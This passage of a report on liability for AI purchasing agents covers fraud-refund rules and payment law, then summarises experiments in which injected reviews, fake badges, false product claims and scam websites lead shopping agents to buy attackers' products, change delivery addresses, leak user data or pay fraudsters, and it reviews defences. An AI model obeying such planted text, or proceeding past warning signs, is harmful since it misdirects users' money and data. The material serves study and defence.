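This pattern is what we would expect if the argument is right, although part of it would appear without any rule. Frontier ranked the firms by their results over nine months of 2023. Some of the firms ranked worst were probably having an unusually bad period and would have improved anyway, while some ranked best would have got worse. The interviews suggest that the rule also had an effect. A firm outside the voluntary code called it "the main driver behind the investment", and firms generally reported their clearest changes in the checks on incoming money, for which they had just become liable.

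Some of the fraud seems to have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses on transfers abroad were fairly stable until 2023, then rose from £21 million to £60 million in two years. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, but that growth began well before the rule.

The overall balance depends heavily on displacement. Frontier puts the extra costs of prevention and administration at £44–56 million a year, so a £73 million reduction in fraud leaves a gain of £17–29 million. It then adds £18 million for scams that victims had yet to report and subtracts £39 million, assuming the rule caused the whole increase in transfers abroad. The result ranges from a £4 million loss to an £8 million gain. Frontier still expects a gain because it thinks scams would otherwise have increased.

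### Whether refunds make customers careless

The usual objection to refunds is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else covers their losses. Customers might stop checking sellers, or report scams that never happened to claim the money.

The evidence so far gives little support to this. PSR reports that banks rejected 3% of claims because the customer had taken too little care, with no sign of an increase. Invented claims accounted for 0.5% of the value claimed, according to Frontier. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026), a law firm's note, records that the regulator saw no evidence of significant moral hazard.

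Both percentages could be too low. Banks told Frontier that the exception for careless customers was hard to use even when they believed it applied, and a few suspected more invented claims than they could prove. Only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew that the rule existed, so most of them could not have become careless because of it. The rule did not cause a rush of careless payments in its first year, but that is weak evidence of what people will do once refunds are widely known.

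Covering losses from purchasing agents may make users and developers less careful. A user who expects a refund may give the agent a higher spending limit, and a developer may spend less on security if a bank covers its mistakes. Insuring the user will not make the language model itself shop less carefully.

### Putting the loss on whoever can prevent it

Many economists and lawyers favour placing a loss on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. That party then has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent.

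Let k be the yearly cost of a precaution, B the yearly losses it would prevent, and s the share of those losses that a firm bears. The firm gains from the precaution only if sB > k. Suppose a bank could prevent £50,000 of scam losses by spending £30,000. If it bears the whole loss, it gains £20,000 from the precaution. If it bears half, it saves only £25,000 and has no financial reason to act, even though the precaution would leave the bank and its customers £20,000 better off overall.

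An equal split therefore weakens each bank's incentive. It can still be better than placing the whole loss on one bank, because the two can detect different signs of fraud. The payer's bank knows how its customer normally behaves, and the receiving bank can notice that a new account is collecting money from dozens of strangers. A bank that bears none of the loss (s = 0) has no financial reason to look for these signs. The banks also need to act quickly, because the money is soon gone. Under the rule, the payers' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for a refund.

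The banks make a similar argument about other companies. According to Business Quarter, 58% of authorised scams in the first half of 2026 began on online platforms and 16% through telephone and text networks. UK Finance wants both industries to help pay for prevention, and online marketplaces to verify their sellers. The banks would save money if others shared the cost, but a marketplace knows more about a seller than a bank does.

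### Ross Anderson's comparison of British and American banks

In his influential paper "Why Cryptosystems Fail" (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson studied how criminals stole money through cash machines. He found that they rarely broke the encryption. Most frauds came from mistakes in setting up the systems and from poor management.

American and British banks treated customers' complaints about these frauds differently. In 1980 a court ruled against Citibank, which had insisted that its customer Dorothy Judd must have made withdrawals she denied making. Federal rules then required American banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove the customer was at fault. British banks tended to reply that their systems could not be wrong, and customers had no way to show otherwise.

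Anderson thought the American rule had encouraged better security. He cited an estimate that false claims by customers cost the average American bank only about $15,000 a year. In "Why Information Security Is Hard" (2001), he wrote that American banks spent less on security than European banks but suffered less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. A bank that blames its customers has little reason to investigate their complaints, so it may not learn how thieves are getting in.

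The comparison explains a plausible mechanism but is weak evidence of how large its effect is. Banks kept their losses secret, so Anderson relied largely on individual cases. The two countries also differed in their banks, courts and criminals.

Ingolf Becker, Alice Hutchings and colleagues, including Anderson, later tested parts of the argument in "International comparison of bank fraud reimbursement" (2017). They examined 30 bank contracts from 25 countries and found most of the terms too vague for customers to know what they had to do. They also surveyed 151 people in Germany, the UK and the US, of whom only 35% fully understood the terms they read. This supports placing less of the loss on customers, who can hardly follow instructions they do not understand, but the study did not measure fraud.

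The British refund rule is a better test because it changed incentives on a known date, and more for some firms than for others. But the results are clearer evidence that firms respond to liability than of how much fraud their response prevents. If the regulator had applied the rule to similar firms on different dates, the firms not yet covered would have provided a comparison.

Making a company liable for fraud losses can lead it to buy a defence, but it doesn't guarantee that the defence will work, as the disappointing results of the American chip liability shift showed.

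### When an agent with permission buys the wrong thing

Lawmakers wrote most payment rules for people who use their own cards or lend them to other people. An agent fits these rules awkwardly.

US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. A purchase is not unauthorised if the person who made it had the cardholder's authority. Someone who gives an agent a card and asks it to buy a kettle has given it some authority, but it is less clear whether that authority covers a gift card the agent buys because of an injected instruction. The law also refers to a "person" using the card, and software is not legally a person.

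Under American debit card rules, a customer who gives someone a card or login is generally responsible for that person's payments, even those beyond what the customer allowed, until the customer tells the bank to stop them. If the same reasoning applied to agents, the user could be liable for purchases far outside the original request.

In Britain, a payment is authorised if the customer consented to it in the way agreed with the bank. A user who approves an order with a fingerprint has therefore authorised the payment, even if the agent chose the wrong shop. For credit card purchases over £100 and up to £30,000, the card company shares the seller's liability for a breach of contract or a false statement.

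The October 2024 refund rule would help few users of agents, because it excludes card payments. Its wording may cause difficulty even when an agent pays by bank transfer. Frontier defines an authorised scam as one in which someone deceives a consumer into authorising a payment, but when a web page deceives the agent, the user may never have seen the false claim.

Chargebacks remain the most useful protection for ordinary purchases, but they depend on what the seller did. No standard chargeback reason covers a purchase where a genuine shop promptly delivered exactly what the agent ordered. The sale is usually binding too, because nearly every American state has adopted a law under which software can form a contract even if no human reviewed it.

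| What happened | User's likely remedy | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| A counterfeit shop takes the money and sends nothing | Chargeback for goods not received | The acquirer, by vetting the shop and holding back its payouts |
| A seller falsely states that a cheaper water filter has been discontinued | Return the filter or pursue the seller over the false statement; a chargeback is doubtful, since the filter matches its description | The developer, by making the agent check the manufacturer's catalogue |
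| A customer review contains an instruction, and the agent buys a gift card from an honest shop | Claim that the payment was unauthorised, with an uncertain result | The shop that published the review, and the developer |
| The agent misreads the request and buys a toaster | Return it; normally no chargeback | The developer, or the user if the request was vague |
| Thieves reuse a card number that the agent typed into a fake shop | Refund for unauthorised fraud | The developer, by using a payment token |

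Buyers can fix many of the cheaper mistakes by returning what they bought. British and European shoppers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days for any reason. This right is worth little if the seller has disappeared, and it often does not cover digital goods that the buyer has already used.

The developer appears in four of the table's five rows, but none of the usual remedies requires it to pay. Banks, card companies and merchants bear some of the losses under rules written before agents existed, and the user bears the rest.

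### How banks and card companies have responded

American Express promised in 2026 to cover errors by AI agents registered with it, which is the clearest offer to users. Registration could also improve security, because American Express could refuse agents with poor safeguards or remove those that kept making mistakes, much as an acquirer closes a bad merchant's account. The company issues most of its own cards and deals directly with many merchants, so it can see more of each payment than an ordinary issuer. But if it pays for errors without charging the developers or removing their agents, the developers have little financial reason to improve them.

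How much the promise helps a deceived user depends on what counts as an "error". An agent that buys a toaster instead of a kettle has plainly made an error, but one that buys the right kettle from a convincing fake shop has followed its instructions correctly based on false information.

The six banks that published principles in September 2026 took a more cautious position. They are NatWest, ING, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank. Reuters reports that they want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a payment, explain more clearly how agents reach decisions and protect customers' data. They also want customers and merchants free to choose their AI shopping services.

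None of the proposals that Reuters lists settles who should pay for a mistake, though the banks' report acknowledges that customers do not know "who they will need to go to if things go wrong". According to PYMNTS, the banks want an auditable record of instructions and authority. Such a record would help to decide individual cases, but not always in the customer's favour. It could show that a developer's agent ignored the user's limits, or that the user's request was vague.

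In October 2026, Royal Bank of Canada told customers that it would block third-party personal agents from its online banking and other digital services because of the risk of fraud and harm to consumers (PYMNTS, *RBC Blocks Third-Party Personal AI Agents Over Fraud Risks*, 2026). The block should prevent a deceived agent from emptying an account through online banking, but it also shuts out useful agents, such as one that spots an unusual bill. The block alone does not stop an agent from typing a card number into a shop's website, a practice that JPMorgan Chase blocks.

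PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks' Agentic AI Policies* (2026) describes a reported regulatory review of how banks' customer terms assign liability for AI agents, and whether they do so unfairly. A term that made customers responsible for everything their agents did would put banks in a position like that of the British banks in Anderson's study. The customer would bear the loss, while the bank and the agent's developer would hold the records needed to explain it.

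### The case for developers and merchants

Developers can reasonably object to covering every loss. They don't choose which merchants may accept cards, and they can't close a fraudulent merchant's account. They may also earn little from each purchase. A developer with a 1% commission would earn 40 cents on a $40 kettle, so fully refunding one order in a hundred would use up its commission on all hundred. It might then restrict the agent to a few large shops, which would make the agent less useful and leave small, honest sellers with fewer customers.

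Developers can also point out that the user often gives final approval, as with OpenAI's Wallet. That is a good defence when the user approves an obvious mistake, but a much weaker one when the shop is counterfeit, because the user relied on the agent to choose the shop.

The formula suggests a compromise in which the developer bears part of the loss from injected instructions, up to a fixed amount per purchase. This would give the developer a reason to improve the model without putting it at risk of bankruptcy. The developer is also the only party that can see many failures of the same agent and correct them all with one update. It should probably bear less of the loss from counterfeit shops, where the acquirer has better evidence.

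An honest shop that ships the kettle an agent ordered cannot know that the user wanted another model. If the user successfully disputes the payment, the shop can lose the kettle, the money and a chargeback fee. Many American merchants will want orders from a recognised agent to carry the same protection from fraud losses as payments that pass 3-D Secure. That would move more of the cost to issuers, which helps explain why banks want to know when an agent is involved.

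Shops do control some of the risk. They publish customer reviews, and they can search those reviews for instructions aimed at agents more easily than each visiting agent can. A shop that profits from agents' orders but leaves those instructions in place has a weaker claim to be an innocent party.

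## Experiments on how often purchasing agents are manipulated

When someone plants an instruction in a shop's reviews, outsiders can rarely tell which agents obeyed it. Researchers can tell in an experiment because they write the page, run the agent and record everything it does. They usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal.

### Injected reviews in a working test shop

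*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, June 2026) describes StakeBench, a detailed experiment on online shopping. It uses a working test shop where agents can search, read reviews and check out with simulated money. The attacker can write reviews, choose their star ratings and edit the seller's product details, as an ordinary reviewer or seller could, but can't change the agent or the shop's software. The user sets a task, lets the agent use stored payment and delivery details, and takes no further part.

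The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and applied each to 12 product categories, for 264 cases. In 156 of these, the injection was indirect, usually placed in a review. In the other 108, the attacker's text was in the user's request itself. An outside attacker could rarely put it there, so these cases served only as a comparison.

Each case ran three times on four configurations, for a total of 3,168 runs. The configurations combined two agent programs, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, with two language models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The results for indirect injection were:

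| Agent and model | Attack succeeded | User's task disrupted | Erratic behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser with GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 3.85% |
| NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 9.83% |
| BrowserUse with GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 4.91% |
| BrowserUse with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 28.85% |

Erratic behaviour includes looping and wrongly reporting that a product does not exist. Direct injection succeeded more often, in 77% to 92% of runs.

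Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Flash raised the success rate by 27 points in NanoBrowser but by less than one point in BrowserUse. A developer therefore can't judge an agent's security from its language model alone.

The averages also depend on the mix of attack templates, because success rates varied widely between them. Two templates used a review to promote the attacker's preferred product, and agents bought it in 53% to 100% of runs, depending on the template and configuration. Two others tried to make the agent publish the user's order details or personal information. These succeeded in 0% to 3% of runs with GPT-5 and in 11% to 53% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

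Both models date from 2025, and their makers have since released newer ones. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of StakeBench on models from the second half of 2026, so its percentages are for older agents.

### Why the user may notice nothing

Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of the runs but disrupted the user's task in fewer than one in five. Suppose the user asks for a particular kettle and lets the agent buy another if reviewers recommend it. An injected review promotes the attacker's kettle, and the agent buys that one. The user gets an order confirmation and a working kettle, and can't tell what the agent would have bought otherwise. In other attacks, the agent buys the right product but also does something harmful, such as posting the user's address in a public review.

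This result depends partly on how Wang and colleagues defined disruption. In the purchase test whose scoring rules they describe, the user explicitly allowed the agent to buy a substitute that reviewers recommended. An agent that bought the attacker's product had therefore finished the task and, to some extent, done what the user asked.

The definition is harder to defend for attacks on the order itself. One review template was written to make the agent change the delivery address or a similar detail. The attack succeeded in 83% of runs on NanoBrowser with Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet none of the runs with that template counted as disrupted. A user whose purchase went to a stranger's address would consider it disrupted, although the order would look normal until the parcel failed to arrive.

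Giving the agent more freedom made attacks succeed more often. One purchase attack succeeded in 78% of runs with the full request. The rate fell to 66% when the researchers removed the permission to pay with stored details, and to 61% when they removed the wording that made the task urgent.

### Products that resemble the request

Wang and colleagues also varied how closely the attacker's goal matched the user's:

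| Attacker's goal | BrowserUse | NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Sell a product of the type requested | 70.83% | 79.17% |
| Sell a different type of product | 30.56% | 27.78% |
| Something other than a purchase | 5.56% | 27.78% |

An injected review is therefore much more likely to get an agent to buy a rival kettle than a gift card. The kettle is also harder for the user or the issuer to notice, because it fits the request and probably costs about the same.

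Some attacks failed because of the agent's own mistakes. In one test, BrowserUse bought the attacker's product in 97.2% of runs that started at the injected text, but in 70.8% of runs that started from the shop's home page, and in many of those it made a mistake before reaching the text. Wang and colleagues conclude that their rates are a lower bound for a more capable agent. That is true only if the agent becomes better at navigating shops but no better at resisting injection.

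The researchers also tested whether agents notice when a review contradicts its star rating, by giving a favourable rating to a review that urged the agent to cancel a purchase. The attack's success rate fell from 56% to 19% with GPT-5 but stayed at 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Noticing the mismatch offers little protection even with GPT-5, since an attacker can choose a rating that fits the text.

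Images can mislead an agent too. In a smaller test, BrowserUse with GPT-5 chose between packs of 8, 12 and 15 cans of Diet Pepsi, and picked the 15-pack in 10% of runs. When the researchers added false bestseller badges to the 15-pack's image without changing any text, the agent picked it in 76.67% of runs. When they also gave the 15-pack a low rating, that fell to 23.33%.

Each condition had only 30 runs, so the true share with the altered image could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. Even 59% is far above 10%. But the test covered only one product and one agent, so it shows that altered images can work, not how often they would work with other products or agents.

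### Persuasion and injection compared

The earlier *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, October 2025) compared injected instructions with ordinary sales tactics, which StakeBench did not do. It used a simulated market in which customers' agents negotiated with agents for restaurants and building contractors. Each customer's agent had to find the cheapest business that met all of the customer's requirements.

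Some businesses described themselves honestly, while others used invented awards, false claims of popularity or scare stories about competitors. Two versions contained injected instructions. The researchers counted how many of three possible payments went to the manipulative business.

Among the models tested, all of which are now old, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly resistant, although a strongly worded prompt injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. GPT-4o and two small open models were much more vulnerable. They often sent all of their payments to the manipulative business after a prompt injection, and ordinary persuasion also led them to pay it more.

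Between 54% and 69% of StakeBench's indirect attacks succeeded against agents that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though the model looks fairly safe in the simulated market. The two experiments measure success differently, and they also used different kinds of attack. The injections in the simulated market were crude commands to favour one business. StakeBench's attacks were built into a shopping task, and some of its users had asked the agent to follow reviewers' advice. A model may therefore ignore blunt commands but still follow those that look like part of its task.

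Every model in the simulated market also favored early offers, a weakness that can be exploited without deception. The first business to make an offer won 60% to 100% of the time, and the third almost never did. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gives a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A fraudster's software can reply instantly, whereas an honest contractor may need time to work out a price.

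### Bias spread over several pages

A seller can also influence an agent gradually. *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this with agents whose standing instructions were to choose cheaper products. The attack placed material favouring quality or premium brands in search results and on product pages. Some of it was ordinary sales talk, and some was a fake update to the user's preferences.

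In one example, the user wanted a quick-drying T-shirt for under $70. The agent bought one for $13.71 without the attack, but paid $49.99 for a "Pro" version when attacked. The second purchase met the user's requirements and was $20 below the limit, so a spending cap would not have stopped it.

| Model | Share of attacks that changed the agent's goal |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8% |
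| Llama 3.1 | 67.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7% |
| GPT-4o | 79.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 92.2% |

The result for GPT-5.1 shows that testing with conspicuous commands is not enough. In a separate test outside shopping, a single conspicuous injected command succeeded against the model only 2% of the time.

### False facts

A seller can manipulate an agent without giving it a command, for example by falsely claiming that a water filter has been discontinued. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of a payment protocol that uses signed mandates, found that false claims of this kind worked even on models that resisted injected commands.

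An agent that tries to check a claim can also be misled. In *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads*, Davidson, Šakota and colleagues (2026) had a seller truthfully state that its product did not contain a substance the researchers had invented. An agent that searched for the substance found fabricated pages linking it to serious illness. It could then rate every competing product without the same statement lower.

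The researchers tested this on lists of seven beauty products, food supplements, jobs or rental homes. Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most of these categories, while GPT-5.4 and the Grok models were affected much less. Stronger models were generally more likely to look up the unknown substance, which exposed them to the false pages. Claude models had been the most resistant in the two earlier experiments, so resistance to one kind of attack is weak evidence of resistance to another.

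Davidson and colleagues measured rankings, not purchases. They also supplied the false search results themselves, so the experiment does not show how easily such pages would appear in a real search.

Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) found in *Voluntary Servitude* that similar lies, in this case false safety claims in reviews, could steer four commercial browser agents. However, they tested recommendations for services and ran only 20 trials per attack on each agent.

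### Position, badges and wording

Sellers and shops can influence agents with much milder methods. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) a mock shop page with two rows of four products. They shuffled the products and randomly varied their prices, ratings and badges to measure the effect of each feature separately.

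They fitted a standard formula for choices. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its price, rating, position and badges. The probability that the agent chooses it from the eight is

P_j = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8)).

For a product with a 10% chance of selection, an "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance to 24.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 19.9% with GPT-4.1 and 42.6% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. With Claude Sonnet 4, the badge added 1.06 to the product's score, which multiplied its odds of 1 to 9 by exp(1.06), or about 2.9. A "Sponsored" label lowered the chance slightly with all three models.

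The formula can also express the badge's effect as a difference in price. The score falls by 1.623 for each unit increase in the logarithm of the price, so Claude would accept a price exp(1.06/1.623) ≈ 1.92 times as high for a product with the badge. By this estimate, Claude finds a $77 kettle with the badge as attractive as the same kettle for $40 without it. In the experiment the badge appeared as the shop's own endorsement, and a counterfeit shop can put any badge it likes on its products.

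A product's position on the page also affected how often the agents chose it. Claude chose a product 4.5% of the time when it was in the bottom right corner and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. All three models preferred the top row but favored different columns. The effect persisted when the researchers told the agent to ignore position, and when they replaced the page with a plain list of product data. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top one, so a single update can make a measurement of these biases out of date.

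Allouah and colleagues also asked another AI model to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. The rewrites raised the product's share of sales by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buyer's model. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no clear difference, but the most successful one added 23.6 points.

Praise has a similar effect when agents choose software tools. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that praising a tool made two small models choose it 43 to 44 percentage points more often. In an exploratory test, adding fabricated statistics and endorsements to the praise did not increase the effect.

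Sellers' claims that sway agents about equally often can differ widely in how much they make the user overpay. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) offered agents two equivalent products, added a seller's claim to one, and raised that product's price until the agent chose it only half the time. Six kinds of claim each won at least 95% of choices when the prices were equal. But the weakest offset a price increase of only 1.6%, or $1.60 on a $100 pair of headphones, while the strongest offset 21.4%, or $21.40. The study mainly used GPT-4o, so the exact amounts may not apply to newer agents.

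### Staged fake shops

In all of these experiments, the shop or business delivers what it sells, unlike a spoofed merchant. The security company Guardio staged a purchase at a fake shop in 2025. Such a demonstration can show that an agent will pay a spoofed merchant, but measuring how often this happens requires testing on many websites.

For *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings, and ran the copies on their own computers. They also built 53 legitimate websites in the same way to check that agents weren't simply refusing everything.

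The study appeared in November 2026 and tested six recent models, several of them smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' best. The share of tasks in which agents took the harmful final step, such as paying or handing over a password, ranged from 11% with GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of the tasks on legitimate websites. The harmful-step rates can't be compared directly with StakeBench's because the attacks were different.

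Agents were more willing to make a payment than to disclose login details or give access to a cryptocurrency wallet. Similarly, in StakeBench, GPT-5 bought the attacker's product far more readily than it revealed personal data. The models may have learned to treat password requests as suspicious, whereas payment requests are a normal part of shopping.

The researchers also asked the same models directly whether each website was a scam. They recognised 88% to 100% of the scams and mistook at most 9% of the legitimate sites for scams. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised 98%, although it had been deceived in more than a third of the tasks. The models could usually identify a scam when asked, but they did not always do so while trying to complete a purchase.

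Some agents noticed a warning sign but went ahead anyway. One sent a $150 deposit to the private owner of a rental, although the website stated that the deposit would not count towards the rent. Wu and colleagues found that agents sometimes treated the user's original request as permission to accept whatever terms the website added.

Every scam site in the test showed at least one visible sign of fraud before the final step. The researchers added that sign on about half of the sites, because the real fraud became apparent only after payment. A careful copy of a kitchen shop might show no such sign, and agents could do worse there. However, each test began with the agent already on the scam site. In ordinary use, the agent might never find that site, or might choose a well-known shop instead.

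### From success rates to fraud rates

An attack success rate is not the share of purchases that end in fraud. Let e be the share of purchases in which the agent encounters an attack, s the attack success rate, and b the share of successful attacks that the user or the payment system then stops. The fraud rate is

e × s × (1 − b).

Suppose agents make a million purchases, one in 1,000 encounters an attack, half of the attacks succeed, and later checks stop 40% of those. That leaves 300 fraudulent purchases. If only one purchase in 100,000 encounters an attack, there are three. StakeBench and ScamWorld included an attack in every attack run by design, so they measured how often attacks succeed (s) but not how often purchases encounter them (e). Scans of the web don't measure e either, because they count pages rather than purchases.

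Attackers may succeed more often if they can learn from failure. StakeBench used fixed attacks, whereas AgentLAB used an AI model that revised its attacks in response to what the agent did. In AgentLAB's tests of injected tasks outside shopping, a single fixed command succeeded against GPT-4o 62.5% of the time, and a revised attack spread over several steps succeeded 79.9% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both completely. Real fraudsters can practice too, so tests with fixed attacks probably understate the risk for the more vulnerable models.

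Errors in scoring are a smaller problem. In StakeBench, GPT-5, which was also one of the models tested, judged whether each attack had succeeded. Human reviewers checked half of the runs and agreed with it on 90.66% of them. That is accurate enough to show that many attacks succeeded, but not to distinguish two configurations that are one point apart. ScamWorld avoided this problem in its main result because the websites' logs recorded whether the agent had paid.

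The largest omission from these experiments is the payment system. No acquirer vetted the sellers, no issuer scored the payments for fraud risk, and nobody could file a chargeback. In practice, account closures and users' approval of orders would prevent some of the losses.

These checks would be much less effective against a review that promotes a rival kettle. The seller is genuine, the price is normal and the kettle arrives, so neither the issuer nor the acquirer has a reason to object. The user might also approve the order, since they asked the agent to choose. For this kind of attack, b is probably close to zero, so nearly every attack that succeeds in the test shop would also succeed in a real one.

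## Tests of defences built into or around the model

In StakeBench, between 42% and 69% of indirect injections succeeded, depending on the agent. Developers can try to lower that rate by training the model to ignore injected instructions, screening content before the model reads it, separating the software that reads web pages from the software that pays, or asking the user to approve important steps.

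### Training a model to ignore injected instructions

Developers can harden a model by training it on tasks in which something it reads contains an injected instruction. The training makes the model more likely to ignore the injection and continue the user's task. Google DeepMind (2025) did this with Gemini, using injections written by an automated attacker to extract sensitive information. The company reported a lower attack success rate and no significant loss of performance on normal tasks.

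The training depends on the quality of the attacks in it, so developers automate the search for strong ones. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a method called Actor Critic. One model writes an injection, the target model returns a score for how likely the attack is to work, and the first model uses the score to improve the attack. The score gives this attacker an advantage over a real one, who would normally see only what the agent did. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other.

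Developers publish the results in system cards, the reports on testing that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, from September 2026, uses a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that holds public competitions to hijack AI agents. Gray Swan chose 1,804 attacks that had transferred well from one model to another and ran them in 37 scenarios, which covered coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen. The attackers' aims included causing unintended payments and stealing or destroying data.

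| Share of cases in which an attack succeeds | After 1 attempt | After 10 attempts | After 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other companies' models, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with an attack success rate of 9.2% after 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no protection specific to injection, although a separate safety filter diverted 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model. The diversion made little difference, since attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 diverted runs and 4 of the other 5,471.

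The attacks in this test are fixed, so attackers can retry but not adapt. Anthropic also left out every model that the competitors had targeted, because the attacks were tailored to those models. This makes the comparison fairer, but it means Fable 5.1 faced attacks written for other models. An attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 itself would probably do better. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed its system card in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

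In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect injections and scored 99.99% on direct injection, where the attack comes from the user (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect attacks therefore succeeded 2.87% of the time, compared with 2.94% to 3.77% for the earlier GPT-5.6 models, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. These figures are averages over attempts in OpenAI's own test environments, so they do not show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

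VentureBeat points out that Google's model card for Gemini 3 discusses prompt injection under mitigations but gives no success rate for attacks. Outside tests provide some of the missing evidence. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, and the company describes it as the only known benchmark on which attacks have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has a reason to emphasise successful attacks.

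Training a model to resist manipulation adds nothing to the cost of each purchase. It could make the model too suspicious, but Anthropic reports that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of refusing harmless requests among recent models. That test covered ordinary requests. A better test for shopping would check whether an agent trained this way still follows honest instructions on a product page, such as entering a discount code before paying.

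### What retries and new attacks do to the figures

The success rate of a single attack can understate the risk from repeated attempts. When Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt to manipulate it succeeded 17.8% of the time, according to VentureBeat. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

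If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 15 attempts would have given a 95% chance of at least one success, and 200 would have made one practically certain. The actual rate was well below that, so attacks must have almost always failed in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. An attacker who can choose where to attack will look for scenarios where attacks succeed quickly.

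Browser tests most closely resemble shopping. An attacker that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 across 129 browser environments before safeguards were added. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attacks succeeded against its successor, Opus 5, across 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic obtained that result in its own software, so some of the improvement may come from safeguards around the model.

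No attack succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result but does not establish that the true success rate is zero. If each scenario were an independent trial in which the attack had a 2.3% chance of success, there would be a 5% chance that none would succeed.

Opus 5's other results also show how quickly a fixed test goes out of date. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Fable 5.1 card reports 4.8% for the same model on a larger test with nine new scenarios and 670 new attacks. The newer attacks probably account for most of the rise, a small example of what happens when attackers keep working after a model's release.

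A new model can also do worse than the one before it. OpenAI's robustness score fell from 99.8% for GPT-5.4-thinking to 96.3% for GPT-5.5, and Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 on Anthropic's coding test. If a developer updates the model behind a purchasing agent, the user's risk can rise even if the agent's settings stay the same.

### Detectors that screen what the agent reads

A detector is a separate model, often a small one, that reads a page or message before the agent does and estimates whether it contains an injection. The software can then delete the passage, warn the agent or stop the task. A developer can add a detector to any agent without retraining the main model, and small detectors need little computing power.

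False alarms are the main drawback of detectors. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, argue that detectors need an extremely low false-alarm rate and that many existing ones fall short. False alarms are a bigger problem in shopping because an agent reads many pages for each purchase. If it reads 30 harmless pages to choose a kettle, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages would interrupt 26% of such purchases (1 − 0.99³⁰), and one that wrongly flags 0.1% would interrupt 3%.

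Detectors also tend to work best on attacks like those their developers collected. SecurityBrief US reports that in Google's 2025 tests of defences for Gemini, standard measures greatly reduced the success of simple attacks but were less effective against adaptive ones.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) made this point much more broadly in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its safety rules), tuning each attack to the defence. Most of the defences failed, including many that had stopped almost every attack in their developers' own tests. Those tests had mainly used attacks that existed before the defence did.

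Jacob and colleagues note that adaptive attackers can find strong injections even when they see only a model's outputs and not its weights. Someone can get about the same access by subscribing to a shopping agent and pointing it at their own web page.

Later tests suggest that better safeguards can still help a great deal. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The safeguards included classifiers that scan untrusted content.

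| Share of attacks that succeeded | Model alone | With older safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
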